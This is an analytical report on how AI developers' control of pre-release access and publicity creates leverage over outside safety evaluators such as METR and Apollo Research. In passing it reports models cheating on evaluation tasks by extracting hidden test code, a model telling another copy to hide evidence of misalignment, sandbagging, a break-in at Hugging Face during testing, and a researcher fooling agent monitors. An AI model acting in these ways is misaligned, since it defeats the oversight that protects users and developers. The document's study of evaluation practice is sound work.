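# How early model access and publicity give AI developers leverage over evaluators they do not pay

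## Who tests AI models before release, and who pays

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build and release them and run their own safety tests. Evaluators are outside organisations that check or extend this work by testing the models or reviewing the developers' safety claims. They look mainly for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and for signs that a model would deceive the people in charge of it.

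OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of this work from the developer's side. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to the model. Before the launch of GPT-5, such teams tested how well the model could work unaided on long tasks, plan laboratory work in biology and attack computer systems, and whether it would scheme against its overseers. In a methodology review, outsiders examine experiments that the developer has run. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, its models that anyone can download and modify, after its staff had retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so the reviewers recommended changes to its methods. OpenAI also asks specialists to try models on scenarios from their own fields and score how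 much the models would help a novice.

Evaluations have grown more elaborate along with the models. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Much of the testing now concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and evaluators need more from the developer to test them.

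In a June 2026 evaluation, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) used a suite of software tasks to estimate how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. It let METR read the raw chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before answering. It also provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

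Usually the developer commissions the evaluation. *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) collects companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute's questions about safety practices. Asked whether it had commissioned outside tests before deployment, OpenAI replied that it worked with the American and British government institutes and with three private evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its model o3 (snapshots from before the model was finished) and then the launch candidates. This is pre-release access, meaning use of a model, or of information about it, before the public can have it.

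METR itself chooses some of the models it evaluates. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks twelve as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Evaluators can test any model that is open to the public, but only the developer can give them access before release.

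The developer summarises the evaluator's results in its launch documents, mainly in the system card, a report on a new model's tests and risks. The evaluator may also publish a longer account. OpenAI reviews these accounts for confidentiality and accuracy, and evaluators need its approval to publish them. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on the earlier model o1 both went through this process.

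METR has been careful not to call its work auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, that its work on them amounted to informal pilots, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. The distinction matters because readers who know financial audits will expect an auditor to follow common standards and have a right to see the books, while an AI evaluator mostly has only what the developer has agreed to send.

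### Donations, fees and taxes

Donors pay for the staff and computing at METR, AI developers pay for them at Apollo Research, and taxpayers pay for them at the government institutes.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" for its evaluations and for its research and engineering more generally. Developers meter and price the use of their models in tokens, so the free allowance saves METR money. Its disclosed donors include The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, along with several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports METR, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Where METR cannot remove a conflict of interest,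 it says it will disclose the conflict in the relevant assessment.

METR has had free use of models since its early work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* mentions non-public access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, at a time when METR had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR has, however, changed how it treats personal donations from developers' employees. It used to be open to them on certain conditions, which included taking nothing from senior decision-makers and keeping the employees' share below half of its funding. This limit was loose, since in principle almost half the budget could have come from people whose salaries depended on the companies under test.

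METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This includes money that an employee directs but does not own, for instance by advising a charitable fund. METR states the rule in parentheses and gives no reason for it there. The rule closes a route by which salaries paid by a developer could end up funding salaries at its evaluator, but it does not cover tokens.

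While appealing for donations under the older rule, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, stressed that METR had taken no payment from developers for running evaluations, but conceded that it was certainly not immune from conflicting incentives. Her examples were gifts from developers' employees and free access to models, which several companies continued to provide for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. METR has since stopped accepting the gifts but kept the access. Her concession is credible because she knew the pressures firsthand and had a strong reason to play them down in an appeal that rested on METR's independence. It does not show that any report was milder than it should have been, since people can resist conflicting incentives.

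It is also unclear which evaluators count as unpaid, because OpenAI and METR differ on whether free model use is compensation. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors and says that some decline it. It lists subsidised use of its models, through credits or otherwise, as a form of compensation alongside direct payment. METR says that it "does not accept compensation for any of this work" and, in the next sentence, that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. Not counting tokens as compensation is easy to defend when METR uses them to test the provider's own model, because they are an expense of the work and leave METR no richer. It is harder to defend when METR uses them for general research and engineering, because they save money that donors would otherwise have to provide.

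Apollo Research, an evaluator best known for testing whether models scheme, thinks developers should pay. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluation should grow into a proper industry like larger, older ones, and that this requires fair pay for the work. It therefore generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field has matured enough for other mechanisms to look promising. OpenAI similarly argues that outside assessment must be well funded to last.

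Apollo has four safeguards. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and OpenAI says it never makes payment contingent on results. Apollo also refuses grants and investments outside the evaluation contract from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would lead to its research or results being misrepresented.

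These rules guard against crude attempts to buy a verdict, but they do less about ordinary commercial pressure. A client that dislikes this year's report can hire another evaluator next year, and no clause about contingent pay prevents that. Apollo is aware of the danger, since the same norms commit it to working against a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. But its commercial ties have grown. In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, because it expected demand for evaluations that a nonprofit would find hard to meet at scale. It raised money from investors and set up a separate arm to build tools for monitoring AI agents, intended first for companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. A developer could then be buying software from Apollo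 while Apollo evaluates its models, which the four published safeguards do not mention. However, Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put its mission before other considerations. Philanthropy also still funds part of its research and its work on governance.

The main government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do not need fees or gifts, but their access to unreleased models depends largely on agreements with the developers. Their work can go well beyond running standard tests. OpenAI describes a collaboration in which CAISI specialists in cybersecurity and AI agent security searched its systems, including ChatGPT Agent, for new vulnerabilities.

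The private arrangements now exist side by side at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four embedded evaluators, whose staff work within the developer: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI. Embedding is meant to give outsiders something close to an employee's view, but not all the pilots go that far. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

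Transluce also published its financial terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither Transluce nor its staff accept payment for the six-week pilot, while OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce may ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

### Fee dependence and access dependence

Fee dependence is reliance on payment from the company being assessed. Apollo accepts it and tries to limit it, while METR and Transluce avoid it. Access dependence is reliance on the company's models, free tokens, inside information, and the visibility that comes from a mention in its launch documents, all of which the company can withdraw. An evaluator can have this dependence whether or not it charges. Apollo has both kinds. METR's policy rules out fee dependence, but METR cannot avoid access dependence if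 it is to keep testing unreleased models.

It is unclear whether developers have more leverage over evaluators that depend on them for access or over those that depend on them for fees. An evaluator funded by donations can still pay its staff if a developer shuts it out, and can turn to models that are already public, so losing access may hurt it less than losing a large client would hurt a firm that lives on fees. But another donor or client can make up for a lost fee, while only OpenAI can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. Donors may also lose interest in an evaluator that no longer has access to the models they are worried about.

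People have long worried that a paid assessor may soften its report to win the next contract. Softening means making the report milder than the evidence warrants, whether by narrowing its scope, choosing gentler words, delaying it or leaving something out. It is much less settled whether an evaluator that takes no fee will do the same to get access to the developer's next model.

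## What early access consists of and what it costs to lose it

A developer that offers early access decides which version of the model to share, for how long, how many tokens to allow and how much to explain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these decisions into access to the model, information about it and time. They argue that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. An evaluator that can only send prompts will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) even if it has seen all the training data. An evaluator with deep access to the model needs more time to use it. A developer can therefore grant early access and still weaken the evaluation considerably by limiting one of the three.

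### The model and its reasoning

An early checkpoint gives the evaluator more time before launch. Without one, the evaluator is unlikely to find a problem while the developer can still easily change the training. But training continues after the checkpoint, and the released model may behave differently, so the evaluator cannot be sure that its results still hold unless it also tests the final version. METR's evaluation of o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released in April 2025, covered earlier checkpoints, according to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*.

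Because released models refuse many dangerous requests, an evaluator with only the public version may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. A "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, removes most of this doubt. In OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o4-mini, which used long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, the launch candidates consistently refused the steps that involved operational planning. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category and seemed able to put together information on all five stages. An outsider with only the launch candidates would have learned that the refusals worked, but little about what someone who stole the model could get from it after removing them.

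Evaluators want the raw chain of thought mainly because a model may sandbag, or deliberately hide what it can do. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but it would not necessarily have been visible there, and OpenAI's system card notes that detecting it reliably will probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR had access to that reasoning when it evaluated GPT-5 four months later. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. However, reading the reasoning does not settle whether a model is sandbagging. METR found no evidence of sandbagging in the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in November 2025, but described its own evidence as weak.

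The access described so far is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads the responses. Grey-box access can add log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word and give more precise estimates from fewer runs. It can also let evaluators train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal computations. Researchers have used it on openly available models to find harmful behaviour that prompting missed, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, according to Charnock and colleagues. The access that evaluators of closed models can lose is therefore mostly black-box.

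### Time and tokens

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Evaluators have usually had less time. The table gives a selection of the published figures collected in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with help from Claude Opus 4.6. Miclchen advises readers who need verified information to check the original sources.

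| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
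| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity) | 8 days |

METR had much longer to test GPT-5 than o1-preview a year earlier, so these figures do not show a steady decline. They also leave out the many launches for which nobody published a testing time.

The best-known complaint about limited testing time concerned o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models*, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that the model would have scored higher with more effort to draw out its abilities. Other testers apparently had even less time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI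 accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had only days for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4.

METR's own 15 days or three weeks was at least twice as long as OpenAI had given it for GPT-4.5 two months earlier. Its complaint is therefore good evidence of how little an evaluator can do even in two or three weeks, though it is poor evidence that OpenAI had singled METR out. Charnock and colleagues think that in three weeks or less evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat failed runs. Evaluators will miss abilities that appear only after such work, so a rushed evaluation is more likely to make a model look too weak than too strong.

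A very short window can also lead an evaluator to give no verdict. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on February 5, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic's system card disclosed this, as miclchen notes, so readers at least knew the assessment was missing.

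Evaluators can run short of tokens as well as time. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, the largest budget METR had used until then. One attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks could therefore use up to about 5.4 billion tokens, although the short tasks need far less. The large budget let METR show that the model gained little after the first 5 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result much. An evaluator with a small budget would struggle to tell a weak model from one that had run out of tokens.

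Free tokens help little if the evaluator cannot use them before launch. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, researchers often have to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer caps the connection's traffic, and the testers quickly reach the cap. Some testers told Axios that they now had days to test a model, down from weeks. Fewer runs mean wider margins of error, which make it harder to say whether a model is dangerous or safe. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought that the windows were short and the caps tight because developers give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said.

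### Inside information and staff time

A test score can mislead in ways that only the developer can rule out. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max therefore includes a table of assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it did not rely on the model for critical internal safety work.

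METR could not have learned these things by prompting the model. For example, if training had taught the model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, METR might have read that reasoning and found nothing wrong. METR did not independently verify OpenAI's assurances but assumed they were true for the purposes of its assessment, so it depended on OpenAI's candour as well as its permission.

Developers can provide much more than such statements. Charnock and colleagues describe a middle level, where the developer explains its testing methods and gives sample sizes and margins of error, and a fuller one, where it hands over complete internal reports and transcripts. Transcripts can show whether a model did badly because it lacked an ability or because the developer's test was poor. Without them, an outsider has to largely trust the developer's results.

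Evaluators also need help from the developer's staff, at least to get the model running properly. In November 2025, METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and estimated that the model did far worse there than in METR's scaffold. METR suspected that Codex suited a different kind of work, but it could not make a clean comparison because, for infrastructure reasons, it could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. A setup guide like the one METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later takes a developer little effort to provide and may save an evaluator days of a short access period.

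### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had most of the access a black-box evaluator could ask for with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still could not produce a reliable measurement. OpenAI shared the final model, the "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, answers to a risk questionnaire, benchmark scores and information about incidents inside the company.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40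 hours) if METR counted such attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left them out. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company under test. METR would have had the trend anyway, but without the scores its case would have been much weaker, even though it could run the model itself.

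The incidents also helped METR judge whether OpenAI would notice if a model were seriously misaligned. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to share. METR warned that if future models appeared to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. It said that no ordinary evaluation before release could rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

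### Testing after release

An evaluator that gets no early access can wait until the model is public, and in the past this was often the only choice. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023, but then appears to have had no special access until some time in 2024. Other evaluators also had little access. Google DeepMind had shared a model with Britain's institute, but only minimally, and it let other outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks with the option to turn off its safety filters. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* has the same gap, with nothing between March 2023 and August 2024, and then eleven reports marked as partnerships. But a partnership does not necessarily mean early access. METR's report on GPT-4o came out almost three months after the model's launch.

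Downloadable models, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR tested without company involvement, are the easiest to test without permission. Anyone who downloads one can study it for as long as they like, retrain it and examine its internal computations, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic normally allows before a launch. Models that stay on the developer's servers are much harder to test after release. The evaluator usually has to use the public version, whose safeguards can hide what the model can do and whose rate limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result.

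Testing after release also comes too late to influence the decision to release, and it never covers models that the developer keeps for its own use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, warns that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and the model itself might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company during training or internal use. The risk became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, as Axios reported.

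Outsiders do not know how far ahead developers' internal models are. When METR projected OpenAI's progress from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started the projection 60 days early in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model.

With the usual kind of early access, an evaluator receives a model a week before launch, which may be after months of internal use. By then, the evaluator has missed most of the dangers that arise inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or the developer's own tests. Losing that week of access therefore matters less for internal dangers than for misuse by the public, where it may be the only outside check before people can use the model.

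### Why developers limit access

Developers have ordinary reasons to hold some of this back. A helpful-only model could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator that works with several developers could unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they show that they can protect it. OpenAI likewise starts by sharing models and information that are public or ready to be made public, and provides more when an evaluation requires it.

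Giving evaluators access also takes up the developer's staff time, and waiting for them can delay a launch. Anthropic said that its early work with METR required significant science and engineering support. Someone involved later explained that Anthropic had been overhauling the systems it used to run its models, which made it hard to keep the model available to METR, and that both organisations kept changing their points of contact. The same person thought that sharing a model was easy once the arrangements were in place, which suggests the work should get easier with practice, at least for basic access.

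Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators connect to a model that stays on the developer's servers or read sensitive documents on site. They consider grey-box access with at least 20 business days of testing clearly feasible today. They may be right about the security risk, but a developer racing to launch still has to accept the delay, which better security doesn't shorten.

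A short access window or a refused request for access is weak evidence that a developer is punishing an evaluator. The evidence would be stronger if an evaluator lost access after an unwelcome report while similar evaluators kept theirs. Even then, the developer could cite security or a tight schedule, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise.

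## What evaluators gain from being named in launch documents

An evaluator that tests a model before release is often named in the system card, where journalists, officials and donors can see that a leading developer gave it access. The developer controls both the access and the publicity. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them.

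METR offers the most useful evidence of what evaluators gain from being named in launch documents, because it publishes the progress reports it sends to donors. But much of its fame comes from research that needed no early access, so it is hard to tell how much being named has contributed.

### Press coverage

TechCrunch's story about the rushed testing of o3 shows that a launch can bring an evaluator press coverage. METR could complain about the testing only because it had tested the model before release, and the headline identified it simply as an OpenAI partner. The coverage was unfavourable to OpenAI, so a developer that gives an evaluator publicity cannot be sure of benefiting from it.

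Most of METR's press coverage seems to have come from sources other than launch documents. On July 10, 2025, METR published a randomised trial which found that AI tools slowed down experienced programmers. Ten of the 23 press items listed on METR's home page date from that day to July 21, which suggests that the trial attracted the coverage. METR ran the trial with 16 programmers and tools that anyone could use. An MIT Technology Review article that METR later recommended to its donors explained METR's time-horizon measurements, which METR can also make on public models.

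Two other items, from May 20 and May 29, 2026, came soon after METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which relied on access to unreleased models at four developers. Their link to the report is also inferred from the dates. The list probably leaves out some launch coverage, since it has nothing from April 2025, when TechCrunch ran its story about o3.

### Donors, recruits and governments

METR presents access as an achievement when it addresses donors. In its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. One was a new programme of risk assessments, for which METR planned to partner with developers and examine whole companies instead of single models. As evidence of recent progress, METR cited its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model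 acting on its own could contribute to a catastrophe. It also quoted Anthropic's comments on the review. A donor could reasonably conclude that developers would cooperate with the new programme, which METR could not carry out without them.

METR had completed a pilot of the programme by the time of its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. It told donors that it had used "unprecedented access" to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. It said this access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR's donation page also mentions the four companies' participation, next to research that did not depend on them.

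METR's findings from this access were unflattering. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It thought they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Donors who worry about AI may value such a warning more than a reassuring report, which gives METR a reason not to soften its findings. However, METR can offer them another such warning only if the companies give it access again.

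METR evidently has enough other work to fill a report to donors without saying much about its access to companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February mainly covers experiments on monitoring AI agents, updated time horizons and problems with METR's trials of programmers.

On August 14, 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for its work, part of a $38 million grant for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. The new commitments were nearly five times the roughly $15 million that METR had said its three lines of work could use in 2026, although they may cover several years.

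This sequence does not show that access brought in the money. The six months began in February, about three months before METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, so some donors may have committed before they could read it. During the same period, the New York Times profiled METR, AI agents became much more capable, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Any of these, or METR's older research, could have persuaded donors to give. METR had also raised the $17 million after publishing only a few evaluations done with developers, so lack of access had not kept it from attracting a large grant.

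Whatever brought in the money, METR will need access to spend much of it as planned. Its listed projects include evaluating monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating AI incidents. METR can study some of this from outside, but it needs a company's permission to test that company's internal monitoring. The funding commitments make METR better able to withstand losing access, but they also mean it has made more promises to donors that a developer could prevent it from keeping.

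Recruitment is harder to connect with access. In the June report, METR credited "strong interest from candidates" and its donors for several hires, including researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. The chance to examine unreleased models probably appeals to researchers, since few employers outside the developers can offer it. But METR did not attribute the candidates' interest to access, and some may have come for the pay or for research that uses public models.

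METR has been sending comments to American government agencies since June 2023, a few months after its first evaluation of GPT-4. These are weak evidence of influence because anyone can answer a public consultation. Its Senate testimony of September 30, 2026 is better evidence. In it, Chris Painter, METR's president, wrote about the Hugging Face break-in, patterns in the risks from AI agents across the industry, and how to anticipate future incidents. He could draw on METR's work with the internal models of four developers, which few other witnesses could have done. This probably made METR more useful to the Senate, although the Senate might have accepted its testimony anyway because of its public research.

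### What developers gain

OpenAI described the benefit to itself in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, saying that it had worked with outside evaluators "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". Sceptical readers give little weight to a developer's own assurance that its model is safe, because the developer profits from the launch. Naming an outside evaluator makes the assurance easier to believe, especially if the evaluator takes no fee.

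The Institute's question encouraged this reasoning. The Institute asked about tests by "independent" organisations, which it defined as those with no financial or governance ties to the company. An unpaid evaluator could meet this definition while depending heavily on the company for early access.

An evaluator can also vouch for things that the public cannot see. Anthropic withheld some technical details from the public version of its 2025 report on sabotage risk but showed METR the full text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions reasonable on balance and confirmed that the public version marked every one. Anthropic could not have given this assurance itself, because readers would have had only its word that it was hiding nothing important.

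In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR accepted the reasons for five redactions but thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of the redacted passages with little downside. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found significant weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Such criticism probably makes METR's agreement more valuable to Anthropic, because readers can see that METR was willing to object. A developer that wants lasting credibility from an evaluator therefore has some reason to tolerate its criticism.

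However, readers may take an evaluator's name to mean more than it does. METR worried about this early on, which was partly why it disclaimed the role of auditor. Someone at METR later explained that people believed it had official oversight of all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if something very worrying happened. METR had no such role and did not want to accidentally make the developers look safer than they were. The more readers trust METR, the more easily they may assume from its name in a system card that it checked the whole model, when it may have run only one set of tests on an early checkpoint.

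### How much leverage a good name gives

Developers benefit from using a well-known evaluator's name, which the evaluator can withhold. If METR disappeared from OpenAI's system cards after years of partnerships, journalists would probably ask why. If OpenAI denied METR early access, METR could still test the model after release and publish the result.

This leverage can grow when the public knows a review is under way. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, although Anthropic could still veto publication. If Anthropic had used the veto after METR announced the review, outsiders would have known that something was missing. The permission also benefited Anthropic, which could get credit for inviting scrutiny before anyone knew what METR had found.

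During the 2025 review, METR requested written answers to a list of assumptions about Anthropic's models, and Anthropic supplied them. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic called for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately, but METR had conducted only one interview by the time it published. Anthropic would have much less reason to spend staff time on the same requests from an evaluator with no reputation.

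METR's leverage is limited, though. It wanted Anthropic to review its text only to remove sensitive information, but in March 2026 Anthropic still had a general veto. Developers can also turn to other evaluators. For o3, METR tested the model's autonomy and whether it cheated on tasks, but Britain's AI Security Institute also tested autonomy. Pattern Labs and both government institutes tested the model's skill at cyberattacks. If METR had withdrawn, OpenAI would still have had outside results on autonomy and four other evaluators to mention. A developer can even skip outside testing. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing the model covered by the survey.

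A new evaluator has almost no leverage of this kind. Few readers would recognise its name in a system card or notice if it were missing. The developer would still have to supply the model, answer questions and take the security risk, but would gain little credibility in return. The evaluator may badly need its first mention to persuade donors that developers take it seriously, so it is likely to accept a short testing window or strict terms that METR might be able to refuse.

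A developer that wants to name a credible evaluator in its next launch will usually find it safer to choose one that readers already know, which gives established evaluators still more publicity. This is an inference from what each side stands to gain, and no published negotiations confirm it. New evaluators can become known in other ways, such as by testing models that anyone can download. OpenAI has also opened its embedded pilot to Goodfire and Transluce as well as the longer-established METR and Apollo.

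### Friends and future employers

The staff of evaluators and developers come from the same small field. Many know each other socially, and some move between the two kinds of organization. In its November 2025 report to donors, METR welcomed Tom Cunningham, an economist who had most recently been a data scientist at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI.

Experience at an AI developer is useful to an evaluator because someone who has worked at one knows which questions to ask and which answers to doubt. Financial regulators hire from banks for a similar reason. But people who share friends and former colleagues may also share assumptions, and may find it awkward to accuse one another of carelessness. Some critics go further and argue that these ties prevent METR from being an effective check on Anthropic.

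The prospect of a job at a developer could also influence evaluators' staff. A researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI or Anthropic has a personal reason to avoid offending the company, even if their current employer would gain from a harsh report. This incentive is plausible but hard to detect, because the researcher need not tell anyone. Apollo Research's rule on financial interests would not reveal it, since someone who only hopes for a job has no financial interest to declare.

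METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but this helps readers only with conflicts that METR recognises, and outsiders have limited means of finding the rest. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its confidentiality policy covers information about developer relationships, funding and access to models, and sorts it into six levels, from public to strictly limited within METR. There are good reasons for this, as donors may want privacy and developers have secrets to protect, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement of what to reveal.

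Working closely with a company's staff does not necessarily make an evaluator lenient. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that watches its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, and METR published that result.

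## When fear of losing access makes a milder report pay

Softening a report may protect an evaluator's relationship with a developer, but it also has costs. Outsiders may find out, and a weaker warning may leave the public less safe, which most evaluators exist to prevent. A short calculation shows when the protection is worth more than the costs. It uses seven quantities:

- *p* is the added chance of losing the relationship after a harsh report. If the evaluator expects a 25% chance of losing it after a harsh report and 5% after a mild one, *p* is 20%.
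- *V* is the yearly value of the developer's access and visibility, in dollars.
- *F* is the yearly fee, less whatever the evaluator would save by not doing the work.
- *T* is the number of years the evaluator expects to go without these things before the developer relents or a substitute turns up.
- *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the softening.
- *R* is what the evaluator would then lose, for instance in donors, clients and staff.
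- *M* is the cost to the evaluator's mission of publishing a milder report, also in dollars.

Softening pays when

*p* × (*V* + *F*) × *T* > *q* × *R* + *M*

The left side is the expected loss from being candid, and the right side is the expected loss from softening. Few evaluators would calculate these, and putting a number on a mission is artificial, but anyone choosing between two drafts of a report has to weigh the same losses.

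All else equal, a fee adds to the pressure on an evaluator, because *F* is added to *V*. Refusing the fee reduces *F* to zero but doesn't change *V*. An unpaid evaluator can therefore be under more pressure than a paid one if it depends more on access.

### Two invented evaluators

Imagine an evaluator that charges fees and has twenty clients, most of them banks and hospitals that use AI. One client is a developer worth $300,000 a year in fees after costs, and $200,000 in access and visibility. The evaluator thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing this developer by 20 percentage points, and that it could find another client within a year. The expected cost of a harsh report is therefore 20% of $500,000, or $100,000. If outsiders caught the evaluator softening a report, many of its other clients would leave, at a cost of $3 million. A 10% chance of being caught makes the expected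 loss $300,000, and the damage to its mission adds $100,000. Softening the report would cost $400,000 to save $100,000, so the evaluator has no reason to do it.

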